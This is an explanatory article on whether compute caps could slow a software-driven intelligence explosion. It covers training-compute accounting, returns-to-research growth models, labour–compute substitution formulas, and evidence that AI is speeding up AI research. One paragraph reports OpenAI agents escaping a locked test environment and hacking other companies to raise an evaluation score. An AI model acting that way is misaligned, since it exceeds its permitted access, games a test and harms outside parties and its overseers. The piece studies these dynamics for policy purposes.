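# Whether compute caps can restrain a software-driven intelligence explosion

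## What a software intelligence explosion is and where compute enters

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keeps accelerating because AI systems improve the software behind their successors, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine that could outdo any human at intellectual work could also design better machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good's version allowed for improvements to any part of the machine, while the software version is limited to improvements in programs, data and training methods.

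That restriction poses a problem for many proposals to slow AI, which rely on a compute cap, meaning a binding upper limit on the computing power (compute) that a company or country may use or own. The proposals target compute because it is arguably the easiest ingredient of AI to count, since it sits in chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. If progress stops depending on more chips, a cap might restrain it very little, or might still restrain it a lot because the AI systems doing the research need chips to run on.

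### Operations, and operations per second

Compute can mean a total or a rate, and the two are easy to mix up. The total is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, that a job takes. The rate, measured in FLOP per second, is how fast the hardware performs them.

Take GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts its training at somewhere between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main phase of training gets between 15% and 35% of the theoretical peak. The conversion they use comes down to this:

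chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours at 30% of peak performance. This would occupy 10,000 chips for nearly four months or 100,000 chips for twelve days, and at $2 per chip-hour it costs $56 million either way. A limit on total operations therefore constrains the run however many chips a company has, whereas a limit on hardware constrains only the speed of training, and the company can compensate by training for longer.

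The largest developers now own or rent far more hardware than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 equivalent to 1.74 million H100s for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The error bars are wide, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap. On paper, OpenAI's whole fleet could have repeated our GPT-4o-sized run in about 16 hours, though the company evidently uses its chips for other work too.

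### What an AI company does with its compute

AI companies use compute in four main ways. They do final training runs to produce the models they release. Before that, they run experiments to test ideas, usually at smaller scale, and these include models that nobody outside the company ever sees. They also run finished models to help with research, for instance to write code or generate artificial training data. Finally, they run finished models for paying customers. The last two uses are both inference, which means running a trained model, so the chips do much the same work in each, even though only the research use feeds back into AI progress.

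Final training runs take a surprisingly small share of R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. Serving users cost roughly another $2 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the necessary figures, the shares are 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates cover only three companies, and they count dollars rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so their share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat lower than their share of the money. Still, it would take a large correction for final runs to account for most of the compute.

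The final training run can shrink while spending on research compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, in a year when its projected research and development compute bill rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Regulating only the final run would therefore cover only a small, visible part of the spending.

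Running models to do research is the use of compute most worth watching. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* included an estimate that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. How far this will go is guesswork. The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario AI 2027 projected that a leading company with automated research would use only 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers, compared with 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating training data.

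### Getting more out of the same chips

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets per unit of compute. If it triples, the same result needs a third of the operations. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year.

Suppose a company's fixed hardware lets it put 10²⁶ FLOP into a training run every year, while efficiency triples annually. After one year the run is worth 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at base-year efficiency, after two years 9 × 10²⁶, and after three years 27 × 10²⁶. Effective compute has grown 27-fold without any new chips. This worries people who write limits in FLOP, because a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in the base year takes under 4 × 10²⁴ three years later.

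*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If hardware were frozen and software efficiency tripled every year, that increase would take a little over six years. If hardware also quadrupled every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025, it would take under three. A freeze on chips therefore slows progress considerably as long as software improves at a steady pace. But if automated researchers tripled efficiency every month, the same increase would take about six months on the original chips. These numbers are illustrative, and the dispute over compute caps is largely about whether anything like the monthly case can happen.

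Effective compute is also a simplification, because it puts every AI system on one scale and assumes that systems with more of it are more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some companies have begun to track it internally by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss (a score for how badly a model predicts its training material). A model's usefulness as a researcher may not follow that score closely.

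### Three feedback loops, and the one that escapes a limit on chips

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training techniques, and the better AI that results improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, leading to chips that perform more operations per second. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories, which make more chips.

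Software improvements take effect much sooner than hardware improvements. Training a new leading model takes around three months, and improvements made after the main training take much less. A new chip design takes many months to reach factories and be produced in large enough numbers to matter, and new factories take years. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over software research before chip design or chip production, because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need.

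Both chip loops deliver more operations per second. A compute cap restrains them directly if it limits operations and not just the number of chips, because a limit on chip numbers alone would allow better chips. The software loop makes each operation achieve more without increasing the number of operations. A company could therefore comply fully with a hardware limit while its effective compute rose a thousandfold.

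### The dispute

The pessimistic view of caps starts with the chips that companies already have. Once AI can do the work of a human AI researcher, a large developer could run thousands or perhaps millions of copies of it on existing hardware. For comparison, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought suggested, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, that fewer than 100 people may be behind today's biggest innovations. The copies would look for better algorithms, including ways to run experiments and themselves with less compute, so developers could soon run more and better researchers on the same chips. A cap that looked strict under last year's algorithms would therefore bind too late, because developers could use newer ones to build dangerous systems without exceeding it.

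There is some evidence that AI can make software much more efficient on fixed hardware. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly gives a new model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is one well-defined task on a small model, so the result doesn't show how quickly frontier training is becoming more efficient. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes a broader forecast. It gives roughly 60% odds that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20% odds that it would compress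 more than ten years of progress into that time.

The opposing view is that every step of this process depends on compute. Ideas for better algorithms have to be tested, which takes compute, and so does training the improved model. Once the researchers are AI systems, research labour takes compute too. Davidson and colleagues accept that last point, treating extra inference compute as equivalent to hiring more researchers. On this view, a cap would slow the loop itself, because there would be fewer researchers, fewer tests and longer waits for each new model. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort would be useful but "by itself, it's not going to drive this enormous capabilities progress".

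Davidson calls limited compute the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion, but argues against it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note he labels as rough. So the two sides agree more about the mechanism than about the numbers. They differ mainly over how far more and better thinking can replace missing experiments. If it can replace them almost without limit, halving a company's chips would delay its progress but do little else; otherwise, even a million AI researchers would be held up waiting for compute to run their experiments.

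One Anthropic experiment provides some evidence for each side. AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 97% of the gap between a poor baseline and the best achievable result. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents used only about $18,000 of compute, which supports the view that clever research can be cheap. But their method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and testing whether small-scale results hold at large scale requires compute.

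Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, found that new data may not settle in advance whether an explosion will happen, because people who expect one can treat each obstacle as temporary, while those who expect a plateau can say each success was on the easier part of the problem.

### Kinds of cap

Proposed compute caps differ in what they limit. A per-run threshold limits the total operations used to train one model. An aggregate cap limits all the hardware an actor holds, or all the operations it performs in a period. A cap on inference compute for research would limit how many automated researchers a company can run and how fast they work. A research-share cap limits the fraction of a company's compute that may go to making AI more capable. For example, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project,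 would have companies devote most of their compute to outside customers and much of the rest to published safety research. A regulator could also tie a cap to measured algorithmic efficiency and tighten it as software improves. In the example above, keeping effective compute constant would mean cutting permitted physical compute by two thirds every year.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

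Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, an estimate Anthropic considers somewhat too high. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. OpenAI had already announced the goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

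Then in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

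The request left the method open. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) reasonably complained that "pacing" could cover many policies. They also found the evidence of acceleration mixed as of August. Anthropic's benchmarks showed faster improvement with its newest models, but Epoch AI's independent index had not yet shown a change. They acknowledged that even full automation of AI R&D might only keep capabilities growing at the existing rate if compute runs short or if each further improvement takes more research effort than the last.

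## When AI research on fixed hardware would speed itself up

The software loop won't necessarily accelerate, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

### The growth equation

Let S be software efficiency and R all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The quantity that matters is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. In suitable units S = R^r, and the growth rate follows from that:

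growth rate of S = r × E ÷ R = r × E ÷ S^(1/r)

E is the effort per month, and the denominator measures difficulty. A month of work adds proportionally less as research accumulates, so steady growth needs more and more effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, or run them twice as fast. Effort is then C × S, which gives

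growth rate of S = r × C × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows as software improves, though progress never stops.

Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings multiply S by about a thousand, which is roughly the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

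| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 16 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.3 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 5 days | 2.7 months |

A compute cap affects the equation only through C. Halving C halves the growth rate at every level of software, so all the times in the table double. At r = 2, the thousandfold gain takes 6.6 months instead of 3.3. The exponent stays the same, so in this model a cap can delay an explosion but can't prevent one. The model's assumptions favor this pessimistic conclusion, though, because compute is used only to run the AI researchers. If they also need compute for experiments, r could be lower on fixed hardware.

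### Estimating r

The best-known attempt to estimate r for this purpose is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They had no fully automated research to measure, so they compared how fast algorithms had improved under human researchers with how fast research effort had grown.

Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. Eth and Davidson consider these four less relevant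 to frontier AI. For algorithms in general, they found that the median class improved by 28% a year while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7%. That would put r around 4, but they place very little trust in this figure.

They then adjust r upwards for two things that training efficiency leaves out. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. This brings their best guess for r to between 1 and 4.

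Holding hardware fixed brings the estimate back down to between 0.5 and 2. All the historical progress happened while researchers were getting more compute, so bigger experiments may have caused much of it. Each increase in hardware may also have made new easy improvements possible, and these would run out if the hardware stopped growing.

So the final range includes values above and below 1, and it depends on adjustments that are mostly judgement. Headcount is also a crude measure of research effort, and the image recognition figures measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Nor can r stay constant, since it must fall to zero at whatever physical limit software has. Eth and Davidson still think an explosion "at least decently likely", partly because they see no reason why the first automated researchers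 should be close to that limit. The data are compatible with this view but are only weak evidence for it.

Even if r is below 1, progress in the first year could be alarmingly fast. Eth and Davidson expect full automation to bring a large initial jump in research effort, which might cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two. If the doubling time starts at one month and r is 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They consider this very roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. A hardware freeze might therefore only keep progress at its present speed during that first year.

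### What growing hardware changes

Without a cap, companies would keep adding chips as AI software improved. Eth and Davidson infer that this makes an explosion even more likely than their fixed-hardware analysis implies. But this conclusion doesn't follow if hardware merely keeps growing at a steady exponential rate.

Effective compute is C × S, where C is hardware and S is software, so its growth rate is the hardware growth rate plus the software growth rate. If hardware quadruples every year, it adds a constant two doublings a year, and the growth rate of effective compute can keep rising only if the software growth rate does.

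New chips also speed up software progress because they can run more AI researchers. When r is below 1, software growth settles at r ÷ (1 − r) times the growth rate of hardware, with both measured in doublings per year. At r = 0.5, they would grow equally fast, so if hardware quadrupled every year, software would too. Progress would be very quick, but it wouldn't accelerate. When r is above 1, progress accelerates with or without new chips, and new chips only make this happen sooner.

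Below the threshold, software growth depends on hardware growth, so it gradually fades after a hardware freeze. Above the threshold, a freeze only delays developers somewhat.

All of this assumes that r is the same whether or not hardware is growing, but Eth and Davidson's downward adjustment suggests it may not be. If r is 1.5 while compute grows and 0.8 once it stops growing, a compute cap could prevent an intelligence explosion.

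### How long each generation takes

In the table's r = 2 row, the doubling times never add up to more than about 3.4 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model implies that software becomes infinitely efficient by then. Nobody seems to believe that, but how the model breaks down is informative.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of an intelligence explosion reach infinity partly because of the kind of equation people have chosen. The usual models make the speed of improvement proportional to some power of current capability, S. Any power above 1 produces a vertical asymptote, a date by which S passes every finite level. But growth can be faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote. If the speed is proportional to S × log S, for example, the growth rate keeps rising forever, but S is finite on every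 date.

Ord emphasises generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. A vertical asymptote requires generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If generation time has a floor, no series of improvements, however large, can produce an asymptote. At r = 2, the tenth doubling would have to take about 32 hours, whereas training a new leading model currently takes around three months.

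Eth and Davidson had concluded that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. With a thirtyfold gain, they might cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. They could also rely more on fine-tuning and on the software around a model, which don't require a new run from scratch. Ord would reply that this works only until training time can't fall any further, at which point the faster-than-exponential phase probably ends.

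The lack of an asymptote isn't very reassuring in practice. Suppose each generation takes three months and successive generations improve efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, software would be 1,024 times as efficient. Ord also points out that these models describe an explosion in efficiency, in which the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. Since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter, he treats the result as something of a lower bound.

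A compute cap can also work by lengthening the time between model generations. A training run that needs a given number of operations takes twice as long on half the chips. Developers could train smaller models instead, but they would then lose some of the improvement each generation is supposed to bring.

### Signs that the loop is running

No company has handed all its research to AI, so nobody can yet measure r under full automation. But researchers can check whether AI is already speeding up AI research, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic.

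Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the effect on researchers' output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. Kwa (2026) lowers this to roughly 2.5 to allow for wordier code and for code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The effect on overall progress is smaller because research also uses compute. Under one formula Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output produces a 1.8-fold gain in progress. These are personal estimates, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with them.

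Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they have become are less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. In one METR study, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were using early 2025 tools, so the study is better evidence about self-reports than about current models.

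METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far that the feedback loop is running. Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

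That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in an otherwise unchanged trend. That explanation is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

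Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, but the apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

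Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the company's speed, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under twofold and called a higher figure plausible. The two estimates rely on much of the same internal data, so neither independently confirms the other.

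A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that boost by working backwards from the doubling. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Since the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, algorithmic efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a boost of around ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

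On these numbers, a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. The finding doesn't show that r is above 1, because a large increase in effort would speed up progress for a while at any value of r, and Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period. To detect a software intelligence explosion, one would want to test whether the pace keeps rising on fixed hardware, and no leading company has done so.

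The evidence from Google DeepMind is weaker than METR's measurements. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is a remark in an interview, and the term there covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next system, a definition that is easy to meet.

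### The sceptical case

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about progress, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the work. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

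If Naam's measure of strength is comparable to r, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, well below Eth and Davidson's range. At 0.2, each doubling would take sixteen times as long as the one before, so the feedback loop would die out almost at once on fixed hardware. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies. He says he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

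Some of that data arrived six weeks later. METR's assessment is evidence against the claim that nothing is accelerating. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR found no strong diminishing returns either, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The argument about diminishing returns holds up better. Cotra accepts that ideas are getting harder to find and that the boost from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, but replies that it probably will keep growing as models improve. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra adds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Naam disputes that it compounds, and one year in which labour and compute both grew can't settle the question. If progress at Anthropic is still only about twice its old speed in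 late 2027, with much better models doing the research, Naam's view of the returns will look about right. It will look wrong if the pace has kept rising by more than the extra compute can explain.

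## Whether researchers can do without more compute for experiments

The growth equation for r leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. On fixed hardware, better software could multiply the number of automated researchers a thousandfold, but they would all have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

### Combining labour and compute in one formula

Most of the debate about how much this would hold them back uses a production function that economists developed for factories and whole economies:

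Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, K is experiment compute and Y is the speed of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

If σ is above 1 (ρ above 0), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1 (ρ below 0), they are complements, and the scarcer input puts a ceiling on progress. If σ is exactly 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = L^α × K^(1 − α). Progress then has no ceiling, but doubling labour alone less than doubles it.

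With K = 1, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, a hundredfold rise in labour makes L^ρ 0.398 and the bracket 0.699, so Y is 0.699^(−5), or about 6. A millionfold rise makes Y about 24. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5, so progress can never be more than 0.5^(−5) = 32 times as fast as today.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
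|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

When research labour and experiment compute are complements, a cap on compute slows progress more as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, halving experiment compute (K) slows progress by 30% with today's labour and by 48% once labour has grown a millionfold. At ρ = 0, the reduction is 29% in both cases.

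A general cap would also halve the compute that runs the researchers, so Y would immediately halve whatever the value of ρ. ρ matters later, when better software lets the company run more researchers per chip and it tries to use them to make up for the missing experiments.

### Estimates borrowed from factories

Nobody had measured ρ for AI research when this argument began, so people used values from elsewhere. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7 and ρ is about −0.4. They concluded that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100.

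Davidson's note for Forethought is mainly a reply to this argument. He doubts that the factory figures apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically see the ratio of labour to capital change by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers to a business, but automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, and intelligence presumably matters more in research than on an assembly line. Davidson cites a survey of AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one, though the survey had only eight respondents.

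He also expects companies to adapt. Economists tend to find values of ρ closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because businesses redesign production around whichever input has become plentiful. Such redesign takes human industries years or decades, but fast-thinking AI systems might do it in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, design each experiment more carefully, stop failing runs early, or work on the software around a model instead of the model itself. In the formula, a shortage of one input holds back everything, but developers need only one of these routes to work.

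Davidson argues largely that the ceilings on the speed of progress are too low to be plausible. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up progress tenfold on today's hardware, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't speed it up thirtyfold. His best guess is therefore that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He is relying on intuition, though he has discussed it with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in the low ceiling.

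Davidson concludes that compute would probably limit progress only late in an explosion, because the values of ρ he considers give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This slightly overstates the similarity, since with 1,000 times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Although his is the best-known argument against the bottleneck, he gives only a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware.

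### Whether today's mix is balanced

Setting both inputs to 1 and α to 0.5 assumes that extra labour and extra compute are about equally valuable today. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to this assumption in the comments on the Forethought note. He imagined a world where the only person working on AI is Bob, who has all of today's chips but thinks ten times more slowly than a normal researcher. In that world, the formula with ρ = −0.4 would imply that billions of superintelligences could make progress only a few times faster. Yet today's companies, staffed by ordinary humans, are surely much more than a few times faster than Bob. The same reasoning applies to a company with thousands of researchers and only an abacus.

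Greenblatt also noted that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2025, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the only input worth paying for, and the share of companies' budgets spent on chips should have fallen, but it rose.

Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula, and it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. But he defended the starting point, arguing that neither labour nor compute can be close to worthless at the moment, because AI companies pay enormous salaries and their researchers still ask for more compute. In Bob's world, everyone would notice that labour was the bottleneck. Davidson also thought the objection much weaker if K stands for the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, since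 that number has not grown by orders of magnitude and may have fallen.

Greenblatt has separately estimated, from guesswork and informal polling, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this corresponds to a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on labour. A company would then have to lose more than 80% of its experiment compute before its progress halved, which suggests that a modest cap on experiments would not slow AI much.

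But the same estimate fits other versions of the formula. If ρ is −0.2 and compute has a weight of 0.35, a tenfold cut also slows progress 2.5 times, and unlimited labour speeds it up about 200 times at most. If ρ is −0.4 and the weight is 0.29, the cut has the same effect, but unlimited labour speeds progress up only about 21 times at most. We therefore can't use researchers' sense of how they would cope with less compute to work out how much a million extra researchers would achieve with current compute.

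### The argument from slower companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to gauge this second quantity with a thought experiment comparing three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, about 10 million H100-years, but the staff have very different amounts of time to use it.

| Company | Working time | Researchers and engineers | Their quality | H100s |
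|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | the median at a leading AI company | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | a normal mix | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | the world's best 100 | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as humans, so they can do 50 years of work in a calendar year. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and the post's best guess is twentyfold.

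Companies may choose a sensible balance of staff and chips, and moving away from that balance could do more harm in one direction than good in the other. A wheat field with a hundredth of its water would be ruined, but a hundred times the water wouldn't improve the harvest much. The post replies that AI research has already gone through more than seven orders of magnitude of compute, so the balance can't be very sensitive. It adds that a species of much slower researchers could use the wheat argument to conclude that human-speed research was pointless.

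This makes it hard to believe that research labour stops being useful at exactly the level AI companies happen to have. There could still be a ceiling slightly higher up, since a twentyfold speed-up is below the limit of 32 times in our example. But that ceiling may take effect too late to matter for a compute cap, because a company that went 20 times faster for a few months would already have made years of progress.

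### Evidence from what companies buy

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ from data on AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This produced 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The method estimates σ from how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, σ is the percentage by which they raise compute per employee when the price of compute relative to wages falls by 1%. Using raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

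They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This assumes that bigger models need bigger experiments. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding labour doesn't help without more experiments.

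The answers differ because the price of a single operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the price per operation is the one that matters, this suggests that companies used compute in place of people as it got cheaper. If companies needed frontier-sized experiments, whose price rose faster than wages, they kept buying them, presumably because people could not replace them.

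These two values of σ have very different implications for a cap. At σ = 2.58 and equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour makes progress about 35 times as fast, and then halving experiment compute slows progress by only 3%. At σ = 0, adding researchers without adding experiments does not speed up progress at all, and halving the number of experiments halves the rate of progress.

The data are too weak to support firm conclusions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption and puts the same series on both sides of the second regression. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and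 Wu's much lower share for OpenAI's final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

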